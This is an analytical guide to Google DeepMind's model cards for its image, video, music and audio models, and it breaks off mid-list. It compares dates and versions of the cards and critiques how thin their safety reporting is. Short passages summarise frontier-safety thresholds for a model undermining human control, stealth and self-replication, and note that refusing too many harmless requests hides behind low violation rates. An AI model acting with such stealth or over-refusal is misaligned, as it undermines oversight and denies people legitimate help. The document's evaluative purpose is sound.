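# Google DeepMind's model cards for Veo, Imagen and audio-capable Gemini models: how to read and judge their safety reporting

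## What these model cards are and what they are meant to tell a reader

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes what a machine-learning model does, how the developer built and tested it, and where it fails. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes cards for its generators of images (Imagen), video (Veo) and music (Lyria), and for versions of Gemini, its general-purpose model, that take audio input or generate speech, images or video. The company describes a card on its index page, *Model cards*, as a simple, structured overview of a model's design and evaluation. The Imagen 4 card is six pages long, and the first Veo 3 card was four.

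### Where the format comes from

The format began largely inside Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to every model they release. They objected that people discovered a model's systematic errors only after it had gone into use. They cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later work with collaborators showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Machine learning had no equivalent of the datasheets that makers of electronic components publish to show how a part performs under different conditions.

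Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine headings for a model card: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They emphasized factors and quantitative analyses most. A factor is anything that may change how well the model works, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or microphone used, or the lighting. They wanted developers to report results for each factor separately and then for combinations, such as age and sex, with confidence intervals where possible.

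"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives the example of a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its false discovery rate (the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong) was much higher for older men than for other groups. A single average would have hidden this difference. For speech recognition, the paper suggests comparing word-error rates across groups of speakers. It also compares two versions of a classifier of toxic comments. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did better. The paper uses this change to argue for a new card with every release.

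A generator fits this scheme less easily than a smile detector does, because no prompt has one correct picture. The nearest equivalent is to look at who appears when the prompt doesn't specify what people should look like. For Veo 3, Google DeepMind generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions and sorted the people in them by perceived skin tone, age and gender, according to its technical report, *Veo*.

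Model cards have since spread far beyond Google, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses 32,000 of them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that some developers would keep their training data private. They also doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, whether deliberate or not. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well. That caution still applies, since Google writes the cards for its own models.

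### The headings of a Google card

Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) is a convenient example because the company fills in every heading instead of referring readers to another card.

The first heading, "Model Information", covers the inputs (text or image files), the outputs (images) and the architecture, latent diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes this technique. One network compresses images into a much smaller numerical form, the "latent" space, and a second network learns to predict and remove random noise that the developers have added to the compressed images. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, and decodes the result into pixels. Working in the compressed space saves a lot of computation because most of the data in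 a digital image encode details that nobody can see. Veo 3 applies the same method to compressed video and sound together.

Google DeepMind lists the kinds of material in the training set under "Model Data" (images, text and annotations) but doesn't give the set's size or sources. The company removed unsafe, violent, low-quality and AI-generated images. It gave near-duplicates less weight so that Imagen would be less likely to reproduce its training images, and it used Gemini models to write captions. "Implementation and Sustainability" covers the chips and software but gives no figures for energy or emissions.

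The "Evaluation" section is about quality. Human raters compared Imagen 4's pictures with those of other models on GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts. Google DeepMind charts the results as Elo scores, which use a rating method from chess to turn many pairwise wins and losses into one number per model. The limitations under "Intended Usage and Limitations" are also about quality. For instance, Imagen 4 struggles to draw an exact number of objects or show the relative size of two things.

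Safety comes last and takes up one page, most of it a description of four procedures:

- Development evaluations are tests during the making of the model, here for violence, hate and sexual content.
- Assurance evaluations come from specialists outside the development team. In the Veo report, Google DeepMind adds that these specialists keep their test prompts strictly apart from the training data.
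- Red teaming is deliberate attack, in which testers try to make the model misbehave in order to find its weak points.
- Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviews the results and decides on release.

In the Imagen 4 card, "independently" means independently of the development team, not of Google. The card also describes its safety results in less detail than its procedures. The quality section charts scores for each competing model, whereas the safety section makes a single comparison, that Imagen 4 did about as well as Imagen 3 or better, and gives no numbers.

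The page ends with risks and mitigations. Google DeepMind sorts the risks into deliberate misuse and accidental failure during ordinary use. One of the mitigations is SynthID, the company's watermark for AI-generated images, video and audio. People cannot see or hear it, but software can detect it and so identify the file as synthetic. The watermark helps people check whether a picture is real, but it does not stop a model from producing a harmful one. In the Imagen 4 card, Google DeepMind writes that the post-training mitigations "may include" filters and SynthID, which is weaker than stating that they do.

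### Reports, system cards and addenda

A model card is the shortest of several documents that Google may publish about a model. Google DeepMind compares its technical reports to academic papers in its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), and it promised a report for each family of models in its *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025).

Veo 3 has both a model card and a longer technical report, so a reader can compare them to see what the card leaves out. The report describes the design of the test on 140 professions. The original version of Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) gives only the result, a skew towards lighter skin tones. Neither document includes the figures for each group that Mitchell and colleagues asked for. The documents also describe the red teamers slightly differently, as internal teams and recruited participants in the report and as internal and external teams in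 the card.

The Veo report also says that Google DeepMind writes *internal* model cards, which record critical performance and safety metrics, before it releases a model. The public card is a separate document, so Google DeepMind may have run a test and recorded the result internally even if the public card omits it.

Google DeepMind also publishes reports under its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), the company's rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. An FSF report describes in detail the tests those rules call for. According to the company's website, these reports contain the full results and the model cards contain summaries. For example, the card for Gemini 3 Pro has a one-page table of results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has the same table and the reasoning behind it. On cyber attacks, the company writes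 in the report that it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers.

OpenAI usually calls its safety report a system card, because it covers the filters around a model as well as the model itself. An addendum extends a system card to a new feature, such as image generation or voice. No one enforces these labels, so a document's contents are a better guide than its name. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses the phrase "this model card" in its introduction, and Fortune (2025) treated the two terms as synonyms when it reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

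### Standalone generators and Gemini variants

Google DeepMind's index page lists Gemini models separately from "generative models", and the division affects how much a reader can learn from one card. Imagen, Veo and Lyria are standalone generators. The Gemini variants are adapted from a larger parent model, and the company refers readers to the parent model's card for much of their documentation.

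For architecture, training data, hardware, acceptable use, safety policies, and risks and mitigations, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) does little more than refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card. Its new information is mostly about the product, such as how much audio each version accepts and the tendency of the translated voice to change after a long pause.

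This arrangement is a problem because the parent and the variant can do different things. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists text as the model's only output, while Gemini 3.5 Live Translate outputs speech. Tests of the parent's text output cannot show how the variant sounds, or whether its voice creates risks of its own. In 2025, when Google said it would publish its fuller safety reports once per model family, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune said more generally that a fine-tuned version of a model can behave very differently from the original.

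A standalone generator's card can also rely on the card for an earlier model. The ethics and safety section of Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) consists only of a reference to the Veo 3 card and one sentence reporting no regression against Veo 3.1. The two families are also becoming less distinct, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that combines Gemini with the company's media generators.

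### Forbidden content and severe harm

A reader can ask two different safety questions when reading a model card. The first is whether the system produces material that its developer forbids, such as sexual, hateful or violent content. The second is whether the model is capable enough to help someone cause a catastrophe, or to escape human control. A good answer to one is little evidence of a good answer to the other. For example, a video generator might produce gory clips on request but be far too limited in chemistry to help someone make a poison.

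The Gemini 3 Pro card has a section for each. Under "Ethics and Content Safety", Google DeepMind reports automated test results as changes from the previous model. The result for text safety is −10.4%, which is an improvement because the tests count policy violations. But the card does not give the violation rate itself, so a drop of 10.4 percentage points could be from 40% to about 30%, or from 11% to almost nothing.

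The "Frontier Safety" section is based on the FSF. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers four domains of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and a joint domain for machine-learning research and misalignment, which concerns the risk that AI speeds up its own development or undermines human control. For each domain the company defines one or more Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Version 3.0 added the CCL for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Version 3.1, of April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". So far there are two,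 one for CBRN and one for a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the earlier trigger but objects that the company never explains where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The objection is fair, because the definitions of the CBRN TCL and the CBRN CCL differ in little else.

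The framework also has alert thresholds, which Google DeepMind sets a little below a CCL as an early warning. These thresholds explain some entries that otherwise look contradictory. In the cyber row of the Gemini 3 Pro table, for example, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model met the alert threshold but did not reach the CCL.

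To judge a card for Veo, Imagen, Lyria or a Gemini variant, then, a reader needs to settle the following:

- Is this the right card for the model, and the latest version of it?
- Which tests for forbidden content does Google DeepMind report, and does it give results or only a list of procedures?
- Where the company points to a parent model, did the tests on the parent cover the new kind of output?
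- Did the company apply the FSF to this model, to its parent, or to neither as far as the card shows?
- How much does OpenAI disclose about a comparable product?
- Do outside tests and real incidents agree with the card?
- Did any law or public promise oblige Google to publish more?

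## Finding the right card and the right version

Before judging what a card reports, a reader has to find the card that covers the product, in the version that applied at the time. This is harder than it sounds. Google DeepMind revises its cards, puts several products into one, and leaves some products without a card under their own name. The following procedure avoids most mistakes:

1. Start from the company's index of model cards and look under both "Gemini" and "Generative models".
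2. Match the full product name, including the version number and any suffix such as "Lite", "Live" or "Image". If the name is missing, look for a card that covers a whole family.
3. Write down the date in the index and the date on the card itself.
4. Where a card exists as both a web page and a PDF, open both and compare them, because one may be an older version.
5. Follow every "based on" link, and every other pointer to another card, until you reach a model that has no parent.

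### The cards and their dates

The table lists the media-generation and audio cards, with dates from the index as of late November 2026. The last column gives earlier versions with their own dates. Cards marked with a dash may still have earlier versions, because the index shows one date per card and no version history.

| Card | Main output | Date in the index | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
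| Veo 2 | Video | Not in the index | 11 April 2025 |
| Imagen 4 | Images | 20 May 2025 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Text, images | 26 September 2025 | 26 June 2025 (2.5 Flash only) |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | Images | 20 November 2025 | – |
| Veo 3 | Video with sound | 13 January 2026 | 23 May 2025 |
| Lyria 3 | Music | 18 February 2026 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Images | 26 February 2026 | – |
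| Veo 3.1 Lite | Video with sound | 8 April 2026 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio (Flash Live, TTS) | Speech | 15 April 2026 | 26 March 2026 (Flash Live only) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | Images | 30 June 2026 | – |
| Lyria 3.5 | Music | 29 July 2026 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live) | Speech, text | 26 August 2026 | June 2026 (Live Translate only) |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Video with sound | 27 August 2026 | May 2026 |
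| Gemini 3.8 Audio (Live, Live Extended Thinking, Flash TTS, Flash-Lite TTS) | Speech | 24 September 2026 | – |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | Images | 6 October 2026 | – |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Video | 5 November 2026 | – |

"TTS" stands for text-to-speech. A card can exist without appearing in the index. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025), in the first row, is not listed there but is still online as a PDF.

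The "Updated" and "Published" labels on the dates are unreliable. In its index, Google DeepMind puts "Updated" before every date, even for cards it had only just published. Imagen 4, for example, has "Updated 20 May 2025", the day its card first came out. The web pages can mislead in the opposite direction. The Gemini 3.5 Audio page is headed "Published 26 August 2026", although Google DeepMind had published a card for one of the three models in June.

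The index also doesn't show whether a model is still available. Google Cloud, the company's business platform, set 30 June 2026 as the retirement date for Veo 3 Fast. The Veo 3 card is still worth reading because the Veo 3.1 Lite card relies on it for nearly all its content.

### Revisions without a change log

The Veo 3 card is dated 23 May 2025 on its PDF but 13 January 2026 in the index. Google DeepMind does not say in the index what it changed. The most likely reason for the update is a newer model, Veo 3.1. On the day of the update, *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video* (Wong, 2026) announced improvements to the feature that builds a clip from reference pictures. *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, 2026) announced the same improvements for developers, including vertical video and characters that stay consistent from one clip to the next.

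Since the index has no separate card for Veo 3.1, the company may have revised the Veo 3 card to cover it. The matching dates suggest this but don't prove it. Anyone quoting the Veo 3 card should give the version's date, because the findings in the May 2025 version come from tests that Google DeepMind ran before it released Veo 3.1.

For Gemini 3.5 Audio, a reader can compare two versions directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), a PDF from June, covers only a speech translator. The August web page adds two transcription models. The company also changed what it discloses about the translator:

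- In June, it described how it had measured quality. An automatic metric called AutoMQM found and classified translation errors. Other tests measured the delay before the translated speech began, the average delay for each word, and faults such as choppy audio. In August, it replaced all this with a link to a separate page.
- In June, it warned that the translated voice might "change gender". In August, it left those words out but kept the rest of the warning about inconsistent voices.
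- It rewrote the frontier-safety statement and based it on an additional model.

The missing warning is the hardest of these changes to interpret. Google DeepMind may have fixed the fault or only shortened the sentence. The August page doesn't show which, and it doesn't mention the June version.

Google DeepMind documented an update better in the June 2025 version of the Gemini 2.5 Flash card. It explained that the update was due to the model's move from preview to general availability, and it printed the safety results for the April preview next to those for the release version. In automated tests of text answers, the preview's rate of safety policy violations was 4.1 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's, and the release version's was 8.7 points higher. Google DeepMind described both versions' violations as not egregious. A reader who had seen only the April figure would not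 have known that the gap had more than doubled.

In the May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind gave no quality results but promised to share them when it opened the model to developers and business customers. The index lists a later date for this card, 27 August, so that version is the one to check for the promised results.

### Product names and card names

Google DeepMind increasingly covers several audio products in one model card. On 26 March 2026 it published *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a card for one voice model. Twenty days later, the index entry was "Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio" and also covered a text-to-speech model. The Gemini 3.8 Audio card covers four products, and a search of the index for the exact phrase "Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS" will find no match.

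Nano Banana is Google's popular name for its Gemini image generators. The index lists the newest card under that name and the older ones under formal names, such as "Gemini 3.1 Flash Image".

The Omni models are even more confusing. The index has cards for Gemini Omni Flash and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, but none for version 1.1, which Google Cloud describes in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*. Google's developer documentation also covers version 1.1, but on a page titled *Gemini Omni Flash*, without the number. The August card may cover version 1.1 under that name. The May card is a poor match because it lists audio among the inputs, whereas Google Cloud marks audio as unsupported in the 1.1 preview. Comparing inputs and outputs is a useful check whenever a name is ambiguous.

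A card can also be older than some of the models it appears to cover. *Announcing Imagen 4 Fast* (Fortin and Odoom, 2025) introduced a faster version of Imagen 4 in August 2025, but the index shows no update to the Imagen 4 card since May of that year. Any statement in the card about speed, quality or safety therefore predates the release of Imagen 4 Fast.

Only the "Model dependencies" line in a model card identifies the parent model, because version numbers can mislead. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on Gemini 3 Pro, although the name suggests a link to Gemini 3.5 Flash. It also built Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on Gemini 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) names Gemini 3 Flash as the image model's parent.

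### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 native audio

Gemini 2.5 Flash with native audio, a version that processes and produces speech without first converting it to text, has no entry of its own in the index. Google released a public preview on 17 June 2025. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, the product page from that summer, presents it as a variant of Gemini 2.5 Flash and refers readers to the Gemini 2.5 Flash card and the Gemini 2.5 technical report.

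The card is little help because it still listed text as the only output when Google DeepMind revised it on 26 June 2025, nine days after the preview came out. The automated content-safety tests it describes use text or image prompts and evaluate written answers.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), does document audio output. A table lists it for both 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, with a note that it was available only in experimental or preview form. Google says it trained the models for text-to-speech and spoken dialogue. It represented sound in a "causal" form, meaning each moment depends only on what came before, so the model can start answering while audio is still streaming in. The training data for this covered more than 200 languages.

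That report describes the models as of June 2025, and Google kept changing the audio version. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*, Google released a new preview on 25 September. Its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training information ends, was August 2025. The June card and the technical report both give a cutoff of January 2025, so neither can fully describe the September model. Google DeepMind updated the Gemini 2.5 Flash card one day after the September preview, but the title of that index entry adds only the image model. The revised card's "Outputs" line should show whether it also covers speech.

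The finished version became generally available on 12 December 2025, and Google Cloud plans to discontinue it on 13 December 2026. By then it will have been available for a year without a card under its own name. Google DeepMind later included some of its results in the card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, as a comparison. The card reports a test of performance, not safety, in which the models carried out a series of linked travel-booking commands from spoken requests. The September preview scored 66.0%, the December version 71.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 90.8%.

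### Card dates and launch dates

A card is most useful if it is available when people start using the model. The table compares each launch date with the date of the nearest relevant card.

| Product | Launch | Card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4, paid preview for developers | 24 June 2025 | 20 May 2025 | Card 35 days before |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 15 August 2025 | 20 May 2025 | Card 87 days before |
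| Veo 3.1 Fast, preview | 15 October 2025 | 13 January 2026 (Veo 3) | Card 90 days after |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash native audio, general availability | 12 December 2025 | 26 September 2025 (2.5 Flash) | Card 77 days before |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 26 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 26 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 | Same day |

The two most recent launches are the clearest examples. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* and Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026) each appeared on the same day as the model's card. The Android Authority article reported that the transcription model was reaching Gmail, Docs and other widely used Google products.

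The 90-day gap for Veo 3.1 Fast is correct only if the January revision covers Veo 3.1; otherwise the gap is longer. Google Cloud scheduled the Veo 3.1 Fast preview to end on 2 April 2026, six days before the date of the first card in the index with "Veo" and "3.1" in its name. So a preview could begin and end before its name appeared in the index.

An early card is not necessarily a good sign either. The Imagen 4 card was ready well before developers could use the model, as the June announcement *Imagen 4 is now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Vernade and Odoom, 2025) shows. But the card predates Imagen 4 Fast by 87 days only because the company had not updated it for the new product.

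The result also depends on which launch one counts. Native audio was in public use for 101 days between its first preview in June 2025 and the September revision of the Gemini 2.5 Flash card. There is no exact figure for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, because the card gives only "June 2026" and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in June 2026* (2026) places the launch in the same month. The exact day matters if a law or a promise sets a deadline for publication.

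### Following Gemini 3.5 Live Translate to its parents

Suppose that a reader wants to know everything Google DeepMind has published about the safety of Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Starting from the August 2026 card, the reader has to open these documents:

1. The Gemini 3.5 Audio card.
2. The separate page on how the company evaluated Live Translate.
3. The Gemini 3 Pro card, for everything that the audio card leaves to the parent model.
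4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for one of the two sets of frontier-safety results on which the company relies.
5. The frontier-safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, where the Gemini 3.1 Pro card sends readers for details.
6. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), for the other set of frontier-safety results.
7. The frontier-safety report on Gemini 3.7.
8. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), for the evaluation approach and safety policies behind Gemini 3.7 Flash.
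9. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), because the 3.6 Flash card refers to it for the same subjects.
10. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), because the 3.5 Flash card refers to that one in turn.

Google DeepMind built Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini 3 Pro, which it describes as neither a modification nor a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. The references between cards therefore lead back to the third document, the Gemini 3 Pro card, and end there.

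That makes ten documents, not counting usage policies or the pages on how the company benchmarked each parent. A reader who skips the ancestry of Gemini 3.7 Flash has seven to read. The translator's documentation became more scattered within about two months. In June there were four documents, because the card described the quality tests itself and relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro alone for frontier safety.

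The extra reading does not lead to a parent model that generates speech, because Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash all produce only text.

The numbers in these successive cards are changes from one model to the next, and they can't reliably be added together. Google DeepMind warns that it keeps revising the tests and that results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. In the automated test of text answers, for example, the changes are −3.9 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −1.35 for 3.6 Flash and +1.17 for 3.7 Flash. These add up to a fall in violations of about four points since Gemini 3 Flash, but the actual change may be different.

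A card can be inconsistent about which model is its baseline, so that needs checking too. The table in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card compares that model with 3.6 Flash, but a footnote on tone names Gemini 3 Flash. The same footnote appears in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, where it is correct, so Google DeepMind probably copied it without changing the name.

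## What the image, video and music cards report on content safety

With the right version of a card open, a reader can turn to the safety section and look for results. Most of the text there describes what Google DeepMind did, and much less of it describes what the company found. It helps to sort each sentence into one of four kinds:

- A procedure is something the developer did, such as running a test, filtering training data or adding a watermark. In Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), for example, the company writes that specialist teams looked for weak spots in its music generator.
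- A finding in words is a result without a measurement, such as the statement in the Veo 3 card that the model tends to show people with lighter skin.
- A comparison sets the model against an earlier one, as when the company writes that Imagen 4 did about as well as Imagen 3 or better.
- A number is a rate, a count or a measured change.

Some sentences belong to two kinds. The −10.4% for text safety in the Gemini 3 Pro card is both a number and a comparison.

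These kinds of statement differ in how easily an outsider could disprove them. Someone who doubted a violation rate of 2% could run similar prompts and count the failures, but they couldn't check a "low" rate this way unless the developer explained what counts as low. A statement about procedure is even weaker evidence of safety, because it can be true of a model that failed every test.

The table sorts nine cards this way. It includes the Lyria, Veo, Imagen and Omni cards and three cards for Gemini models that generate images. Those three are Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), for the model nicknamed Nano Banana Pro; Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), for Nano Banana 2; and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), for a smaller version.

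| Card and version | Evaluation steps listed | Finding in words | Comparison with an earlier model | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2, April 2025 | Five | "Low" violation rates with filters on; deepfakes worse than those of dedicated tools | None | None |
| Imagen 4, May 2025 | Four | None | Similar to or better than Imagen 3 | None |
| Veo 3, May 2025 | Four | Policy violations, some fixed before launch; skew towards lighter skin; "semantic bias"; deepfakes as for Veo 2 | None | None |
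| Gemini 3 Pro Image, November 2025 | Four | None | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | Four | None | None | None |
| Lyria 3, March 2026 | Three | None | None | None |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, April 2026 | None (link to the Veo 3 card) | None | No regression against Veo 3.1 | None |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Four | None | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, June 2026 | Four | None | None | None |

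None of the nine cards contains a number for content safety, and only four contain any result. Three of those four date from April and May 2025, and the only later result is a single sentence about Veo 3.1 Lite. The index also has newer cards for Lyria 3.5, Nano Banana 2.1 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, and later versions of the Veo 3 and Omni Flash cards. A reader would need to check those separately before assuming that the pattern continues.

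### How Google DeepMind tests a generator before release

The cards cover each step of the review process in a line or two. The technical reports on Veo 2 and Veo 3 explain the steps more fully. Much of the wording in the two reports is identical, so the few differences are worth looking for.

While building Veo 3, Google DeepMind ran automated development evaluations to give its modelling team quick feedback. A classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) examined each prompt together with the resulting video and flagged violations of Google's content policies. It needed both because two harmless items can be offensive in combination. The company's example is the phrase "image of a pig" attached to a video of someone from a marginalised group. The tests used prompts designed to draw out violence, hate and sexual content. According to the report, mitigations "effectively reduced"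 violations in the final model, but the company doesn't give the level of violations before or after.

Developers use these tests to improve the model, so after enough rounds it may do well on familiar prompts without being any safer on new ones. Assurance evaluations address this problem because a separate team runs them and passes only "high-level findings" back to the developers. For Veo 3, that team covered child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, harassment, misinformation, deepfakes, sexually explicit material, and violence and gore. It tested both text and image inputs with large sets of adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke a violation.

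The assurance tests for Veo 2 were narrower. Google DeepMind had a set of adversarial prompts only for text inputs. It explored image inputs through red teaming because it understood their possible harms less well. Its list of content areas didn't include deepfakes.

Red teaming looks for failures that prepared prompt sets miss. The Veo red teamers tried to make the model break Google's policies, get history wrong or produce harmful stereotypes. Google DeepMind then assessed their reports qualitatively and identified new kinds of failure and attack, which helped it decide what the other tests should cover. Because red teamers choose the attacks they expect to work, their success rate is a poor measure of how often the model fails in ordinary use. Knowing which attacks succeeded and whether the fixes kept working would be more useful, but the Veo reports include neither.

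Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council makes the final decision on release. Neither Veo report gives a pass mark or states whether the Council attached conditions to its approval. The launch of Veo 3 therefore shows that the model passed the review, but not by what margin. Google runs further safety tests inside each product that uses the model, such as the Gemini app.

Google DeepMind also gave independent groups access to a version of Veo 2 before general release and paid them for their time. The groups came from universities, civil society and business, and had expertise in societal risks, cyber attacks and weapons. They designed their own tests, wrote their reports independently and shared their raw data with the company. In some domains they did only "high-level testing".

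The Veo 3 report does not list evaluations by independent groups. Google DeepMind again announces "four forms of evaluation" but lists only three: development evaluations, assurance evaluations and red teaming. The company most likely reused the Veo 2 text, deleted the item on independent groups and forgot to change the number. This suggests, but does not prove, that it did not repeat the outside evaluations for Veo 3. The Veo 3 card does mention external teams among the red teamers.

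Google DeepMind tested Veo with its safety filters switched on, so the results describe the model and the filters together. A product with different filters might do better or worse. A system can also avoid violations by refusing too many harmless requests. The company acknowledges in both reports that a model that refused everything would break no policy but would be useless. But none of the nine cards gives a refusal rate, so readers couldn't tell whether a model with a very low violation rate was also refusing too many harmless requests.

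### What the tests of Veo 2 and Veo 3 found

In the Veo 2 card, Google DeepMind reported "low violation rates" in every area of its content policy. Six weeks later, in the Veo 3 card, it wrote that testing had uncovered policy violations and potential abuse, and that it had mitigated "specific issues" before launch. The Veo 3 statement is franker about failures but less informative, because it doesn't indicate how common violations were before or after the fixes.

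The assurance team had added deepfakes to its list and expanded its tests of image inputs. Harder tests find more failures, so we can't conclude that Veo 3 was less safe than Veo 2. The phrase "specific issues" also does not mean "all issues".

The most concrete finding is that Veo 3 "appears to skew towards lighter skin tones" when the prompt doesn't mention race. It came from the test on 140 professions, for which Google DeepMind made 2,240 videos. The company also looked at age and gender, both separately and together, because earlier generators had tended to make women look younger. It then used the same professions to check whether Veo followed prompts that specified who should appear. It reports no other results from this work.

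That finding is useful to anyone who plans to make videos with Veo 3, but it leaves out the size of the skew and the baseline. The baseline matters because a set of videos can be lighter-skinned than the world's population without being lighter-skinned than the people in a given job in a given country. The company had enough videos to estimate the skew precisely. If half of 2,240 independent videos showed some feature, the 95% margin of error would be about two percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat wider, since 16 videos of the same profession are likely to resemble each other. The results for age, gender and explicit instructions are missing.

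Google DeepMind ran the same professions test on Veo 2 but did not publish the results. The skew in Veo 3 may therefore be a new problem, or an old one that the company reported for the first time.

Semantic bias, a false association between a word and a group of people, came up in a smaller, qualitative test. The company gives no examples, but a hypothetical generator might show mostly men whenever a prompt contains the word "genius", even though the prompt doesn't mention gender. A small test of this kind can show that a problem exists, but not how often users will encounter it.

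Google DeepMind described semantic bias in the Veo 2 technical report, in the same words as in the Veo 3 card, but left it out of the Veo 2 card. Someone who read only the two cards would conclude that the problem first appeared in Veo 3. In both reports, the company writes that it shared the findings with its model and product teams. For Veo 3, it adds that it wants to develop ways to mitigate the problem as well as test for it.

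The card and the report also describe Veo 3's deepfakes differently. The card says that the model can produce deepfakes, but that they are worse than those of dedicated tools and that SynthID watermarks mitigate the risk "in part". The report calls the deepfakes "quite good" and the only notable capability from the company's tests on self-replication, tool use and cyber attacks. It adds that users have much less control over them than with dedicated tools, particularly over speech.

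This comparison warrants caution. Google DeepMind doesn't name the dedicated tools or explain how it judged quality. The remark about speech appears in almost the same words in the Veo 2 report, although Veo 2 produced silent video and Veo 3 generates sound. The company may have tested Veo 3 and reached the same conclusion, or it may have carried the sentence over. Also, a deepfake can deceive someone who sees it briefly on a phone even if the best available tool would have made a better one.

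### Imagen 4 and the Gemini image models

Google DeepMind writes that Imagen 4 performed "similar to or better than" Imagen 3, but only on development safety evaluations. The Imagen 4 card contains no results for the assurance evaluations, which covered child safety and the representation of different groups. Those results would be more convincing evidence, because the developers couldn't tune the model to pass those tests.

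"Similar" is also vague enough to cover a small rise in violations, and without a figure for Imagen 3, a reader can't tell whether matching that model is a good result.

Google DeepMind gives no content-safety results for the Gemini image models, though it reports their quality in detail. The Gemini 3 Pro Image card has 78 Elo scores, each with a margin of error. For rendering text inside pictures, for example, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1198 ± 18 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 scored 1150 ± 14. On the Elo scale used in chess, that gap means raters would prefer Google's picture about 57% of the time. The cards for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image have another 62 and 130 scores, for a total of 270.

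Google DeepMind publishes some unflattering scores in the Flash-Lite Image card, where an OpenAI model ranks first in 11 of 13 categories. The company also tested popular uses of earlier Gemini image models to make sure that the new one hadn't become noticeably worse at them. The card shows how far the model trails its rivals at editing text in a picture, but not whether it produces more hateful or sexual images than its predecessor.

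Violation rates are harder to interpret than quality scores because they depend heavily on the prompts. A rate on prompts written to cause trouble will be much higher than the rate in everyday use. This is a reason to describe the prompts rather than to omit the result. Google DeepMind already publishes measured changes for the text output of its Gemini models, where the same difficulty arises.

The image cards also seem to borrow from the text models in ways that don't quite fit. All three contain the same list of forbidden content:

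- child sexual abuse material and exploitation
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as the promotion of suicide
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
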